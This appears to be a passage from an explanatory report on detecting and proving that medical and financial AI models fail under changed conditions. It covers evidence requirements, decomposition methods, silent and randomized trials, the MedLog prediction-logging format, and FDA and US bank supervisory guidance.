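Smaller UK banks told the Bank of England that the pandemic had led them to use more outside suppliers for data and models. Bholat and colleagues warned that if several banks bought the same model from the same supplier, they might all act alike and create a risk to the financial system. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee set out two related dangers in *Financial Stability in Focus*, both of them scenarios rather than documented failures. A weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, and trading systems could take similar positions and then worsen a market crisis by acting alike.

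When banks share a model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may be unable to borrow from the others. Suppose each of three banks wrongly rejects 10% of sound applicants. If their models make independent mistakes, all three banks reject only one sound applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model on the same data, all three reject one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so no bank would notice the difference by testing its own model.

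In a downturn, lending mistakes shared by many banks could also become self-fulfilling. Suppose a widely used model starts to overestimate the risk of lending to restaurants. Banks stop renewing their loans, and some restaurants that could have kept paying go bankrupt. The records then appear to confirm the model's prediction, and a model retrained on them will rate restaurants as even riskier. As in August 2007, the models' users would have changed the conditions, but this time conditions might not rebound quickly, because closed restaurants do not reopen as easily as share prices recover.

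Firms can also act alike without buying the same product. Khandani and Lo note that quantitative funds studied the same historical data, found the same patterns and used a few standard commercial tools to manage their portfolios. Trading agents that run on the same language model might likewise make similar choices, even if different companies built them. A supervisor who only counted how many banks used each supplier would miss these similarities. Comparing how firms' models respond to the same test cases would be more likely to reveal them, but firms would first have to give the supervisor access to models they prefer to keep secret.

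## What evidence would establish such a failure

Without the algorithm's original prices, outsiders cannot tell whether Zillow's model failed. Most other cases in medicine and finance also lack some crucial piece of evidence. To be convincing, evidence that a change in conditions made a system fail would have to meet six requirements.

| Evidence needed | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Skill on unseen data before the change | The system may never have had the skill |
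| A change dated without looking at the errors | Almost any run of errors has some event near it |
| A measured drop in performance | Inputs or alerts can change while accuracy stays the same |
| A cause separated from its rivals | Several things may have changed at once |
| A simpler model or less trained person facing the same change | The system's training may have been useless after the change, or harmful |
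| Recovery when the old conditions return or the model is retrained | The new cases may be harder for any model |

The test on unseen data distinguishes apparent skill from real skill that was lost or misapplied. The comparison with a simpler rival then shows whether the skill was lost or misapplied. The other requirements help to show that the change in conditions caused the system's decline.

### Establishing the skill and dating the change

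A test measures a model's skill only if developers finish the model first and then run it on cases it has not seen, using only information it would have at that moment in real use. Leaked answers have spoiled many trading backtests, and Epic's sepsis model scored well partly because its inputs included doctors' orders. The developers of BEACON, an intensive-care model in Bern, first tested it on the last year of their data, which they had held back. In 2024 the hospital replaced its data system. According to Noori and colleagues, the team then tested the model again on patients from the new system, because the earlier score might no longer have applied.

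The date of the change should come from a source independent of the errors. Suppose an analyst checks a model every month and flags any month with an error count that chance alone would reach only 5% of the time. Over three years, a model that never gets worse still has an 84% chance of being flagged at least once. Hospitals change something almost every month, so an analyst who looks for a cause after seeing the errors will usually find a change to blame.

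A false signal of this kind appeared in Bern. The gap between men and women in BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure jumped to 0.31 in one 18-day period in early February 2026, and a monitoring statistic briefly crossed its warning threshold. The gap then shrank, and Noori and colleagues think the small number of patients in each period caused the jump. When they studied missed appointments in New York, they took the dates of storms and heat waves from National Weather Service records, so the model's errors could not affect which days counted as bad weather.

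The evidence is stronger when a change reaches several hospitals on different dates. If errors rise at each hospital soon after its new laboratory kit arrives, a pandemic or a new national guideline is unlikely to be the cause.

### Measuring the drop

Nobody measured accuracy before and after the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 or the change of kit at Clalit, so neither case establishes a failure. Detectors that work without outcomes can't establish one either. The health-data software presented in *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) assesses input drift and performance loss separately. One part compares the distribution of the data between periods or hospitals. The other trains a model on each period or hospital and tests it on all the others. These tests show how much performance a typical model would lose, but a hospital still has to measure the loss in the model it uses.

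Estimates based on rare events have wide margins of error even when every outcome is known. Suppose 20 patients die at a hospital each quarter, and a model flags 16 of them in the quarter before a change and 13 in the quarter after. The share it flags has fallen from 80% to 65%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of 42 percentage points to a gain of 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, the hospital would need data on about 135 deaths on each side of the change. Collecting them would take almost seven quarters before the change and seven after, and other things would have changed by then. Pooling data from several hospitals shortens the wait, provided that the same change affected them all.

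### Dividing a drop between causes

Accuracy may fall because the new cases include more of a kind that the model always handled poorly, or because the model does worse than before on the same kinds of cases. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how to divide a drop in accuracy between these causes.

A hypothetical model is right for 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones. At first, 80% of cases are mild, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. Later, only 40% are mild, and accuracy on severe cases has fallen to 60%. Overall accuracy is now 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%, a drop of 14 points. The table shows overall accuracy for other combinations of case mix and accuracy on severe cases.

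| Mild and severe cases | 70% right on severe cases | 60% right on severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix, 80/20 | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| Shared mix, 64/36 | 82.8% | 79.2% |
| New mix, 40/60 | 78.0% | 72.0% |

If the mix is changed first, accuracy falls from 86% to 78%, so the mix accounts for 8 points. The lower accuracy on severe cases accounts for the other 6 points, which the method attributes to a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

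How the loss is divided between the two changes depends on the order in which they are counted. If the relation changes first, the model loses only 2 points, because severe cases are still rare, and then loses another 12 when the mix changes. The new mix alone would have accounted for 8 points, so 4 of those 12 arise only because both changes happened together. *Why did the Model Fail?* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the possible orders. Here it would attribute 10 points to the mix and 4 to the relation. A hospital that expects the new mix to last should care most about the 6 points it would regain by restoring the model's old accuracy on severe cases.

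Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new relations on a *shared mix* of cases that are common in both data sets. If a kind of case has frequency p in the old data and q in the new, its share of this mix is proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

The shared mix gives mild cases a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 and severe cases a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15, or 64% and 36% after scaling to 100%. Performance falls by 3.2 points when moving from the old mix to the shared one, by 3.6 when the relation changes, and by 7.2 when moving from the shared mix to the new one. The change in mix therefore accounts for 10.4 points of the 14-point drop, and the changed relation accounts for 3.6.

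Real cases have too many inputs to list how often each combination occurs. The researchers therefore train a second classifier to guess whether a case is old or new. Cases that it cannot place confidently are common in both sets, so the researchers give them the most weight.

The method's result can help identify a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict who was employed in West Virginia, without using education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed most of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and the method had treated the effect of this difference as a changed relation because education was missing from the inputs. In the hospital example,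 severe cases might likewise have become more severe in a way the records don't capture.

In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed nearly all of the drop in accuracy to the difference in ages, and giving the older people in the training data more weight raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people to give more weight to, so the researchers had to add data on people of all ages.

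That last case also shows why the method needs enough overlap between old and new cases. Without any older people in the training data, the method cannot distinguish between their being harder to predict and their having a different relation between inputs and employment, so it attributes the whole loss to the change in the mix of cases. The method also needs known outcomes from both settings, compares only two data sets at a time, and works only for measures that average a score over individual cases. Accuracy is such a measure, but the AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it does not fit directly. An overall split of the loss can also hide a group with a much larger loss. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore look first for groups with an unacceptably large decline, then for the inputs that explain it.

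### Comparing the system with a simpler rival

A changed relation could mean either that the system lost a skill or that it misapplied one, so the decomposition cannot replace a comparison with a simpler model. Researchers should choose that model before they see the new results. Otherwise, they could try a hundred simple rules and report the one that outperformed the AI system by chance.

Researchers should test the simple and complex models on the same cases, which makes a small sample more informative. Suppose that, among 200 new patients, both models are right about 128 and both are wrong about 32. Of the other 40, the simple model is right about 28 and the complex one about 12. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If the same accuracies, 78% for the simple model and 70% for the complex one, had come from two separate groups of 200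 patients, the difference could more easily have been due to chance.

Comparing the old model with a newly trained one, as researchers did for intensive-care patients in Boston, does not establish such a failure, because a model that does worse than its replacement may still do better than a simple rule.

### When the old conditions do not return

Recovery is the strongest evidence when an unchanged model does well again after the old conditions return. Recovery after retraining is weaker evidence because, although it shows that the new cases are still predictable, the model may have acquired a real skill for the first time. For example, a trading model whose backtest contained leaked data might become useful once its developers retrained it properly.

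Researchers can reverse some changes to test whether they caused the failure. For example, a laboratory could run a few hundred blood samples on both its old and new kits and give the model each set of readings. If the predictions are accurate with the old readings but not with the new ones, the kit is the cause. Researchers can't undo a vaccination campaign, so they would have to test the unchanged model on stored cases from before it. In finance, even stored cases are a doubtful test, because developers may already know how past markets moved and language models may have been trained on that information.

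### Outcomes that the system itself changes

When successful treatment makes correct alerts look like false alarms, retraining a model on the records can do harm. Suppose 40% of patients with certain signs deteriorate without early treatment and 20% with it. The original model estimates their risk at 40%, staff treat them early, and the records show that 20% deteriorated. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk for similar patients at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts stop and early treatment may stop too, in which case 40% of these patients would deteriorate.

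Alerts can also change a model's inputs. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of a new BEACON alarm 74% of the time, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have noticed the same deterioration on their own. If the alarms did prompt the tests, they also affected the model's later predictions, which depend partly on how recent the last lactate test is.

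Lenders have a related problem, because they see defaults only on the loans they grant. Suppose a model rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants because it predicts that 15% of them would default, when only 4% would. The bank has repayment records only for the other 800, so it can't detect the mistake from them. To find it, the bank could lend to a random 50 of the rejected applicants. If the model were right, about seven or eight would default, and the chance of two or fewer defaults would be only 1.4%.

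This selection can also make a good model look worse than it did in testing. If developers tested the model on all applicants and the bank then lends only to those the model ranks as safest, the borrowers are more alike and harder to rank. The model's AUROC among them will probably be lower even if neither the model nor the economy has changed.

### Silent trials, parallel running and randomized rollout

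In a *silent trial*, a model scores current patients but the people treating them don't see the scores, so the scores cannot affect care. It also reveals problems that do not appear in stored records, such as a blood count that arrives an hour late. The BEACON team ran the model silently for a short time before showing its alerts to doctors. A silent trial gives a clean baseline, but it cannot show what happens when conditions change after it ends.

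Hospitals can extend the comparison by running an old and a new model together on the same patients, as Epic's customers did with the two sepsis models, so that any change in the patients affects both. The comparison is still not entirely fair if staff see only one model's alerts. If the visible model correctly flags a patient whom the hidden one rates as safe, and early treatment prevents the emergency, the visible model will appear wrong in the records and the hidden one right.

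Randomization addresses this problem. BEACON's developers are running a *cluster-randomized crossover trial* that randomly assigns when each of two sub-units in the Bern intensive care unit receives the alerts. The trial compares deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure with and without alerts. If the model also runs silently in the periods without alerts, its predictions can be compared with outcomes that the alerts have not directly altered. Staff may still carry habits from one period to the next.

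A trial of this kind could also measure the effect of a change that occurs during the trial. Suppose 12% of patients die in periods without alerts, both before and after a new laboratory kit arrives. If the death rate in periods with alerts rises from 10% before the kit to 12% after it, the alerts have stopped helping. But reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 patients in each group, so a single hospital would probably have to rely on more common outcomes than death.

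### A log of every prediction

Most of these comparisons require records that few hospitals now keep. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model, based on the event logs of computer systems. A record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as reasoning steps, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback from users. The system creates the record when the model starts to run, so the log includes even failed runs, and adds the outcome later.

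With these records, investigators could check whether someone had updated the model between two tests. They could also compare the model afterwards with a simpler one given exactly the same information. Noori and colleagues tried the format in four places.

| Place | Model's task | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predict severe tetanus | 15 | 3,406 |
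| San Diego | Answer questions about sepsis care from patients' notes | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In New York, the logs showed that patients missed 59% of evening appointments, while the model had predicted 32%. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error was too small to affect an overall score. A far larger share of these visits were for women's health than at other times of day. In Ho Chi Minh City, alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering. Most of the model's training data came from studies that covered only the first five days in hospital, so it had seen few recovering patients. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only 15 patients.

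In the San Diego logs, when the language model answered the same question about a patient several times, its answers agreed 95% of the time on average. Agreement is easier to record than accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because a model can be consistently wrong.

MedLog includes outcomes only when hospitals can obtain them. Even a complete log cannot show what would have happened to a patient without the alert, so hospitals still need data from periods or patients without alerts.

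### What regulators ask for

US regulators increasingly recommend monitoring but require little of it. The recommendations in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, are nonbinding. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA warns in the draft that performance may degrade in use and advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring it after a device goes on sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, the agency asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them (FDA, 2026).

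According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has acknowledged that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Manufacturers' groups replied that existing controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Where those controls depend on complaints and reports of single incidents, they are unlikely to reveal a gradual rise in a device's error rate.

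On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in practice. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of their data, and post the results on public dashboards. A year of data can reveal poor performance, but it will capture only the changes that occur in that year. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how to spot malfunctions and who may switch a device off.

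US bank supervisors give more detailed advice in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued jointly to replace guidance from 2011. It describes testing models on data from other periods, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring whether they still work as products, clients and markets change. It also advises banks to apply the same principles to models they buy, and to consider whether shared data or assumptions could make several of their models fail together.

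The guidance covers the need to show that a model performed well on unseen data and that its performance then measurably dropped. It also mentions benchmarking against other models, but only as one way to check a model's design. A bank could follow all the guidance and still not know whether a simpler credit model would have done better in a recession.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover trading agents that run on language models. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.
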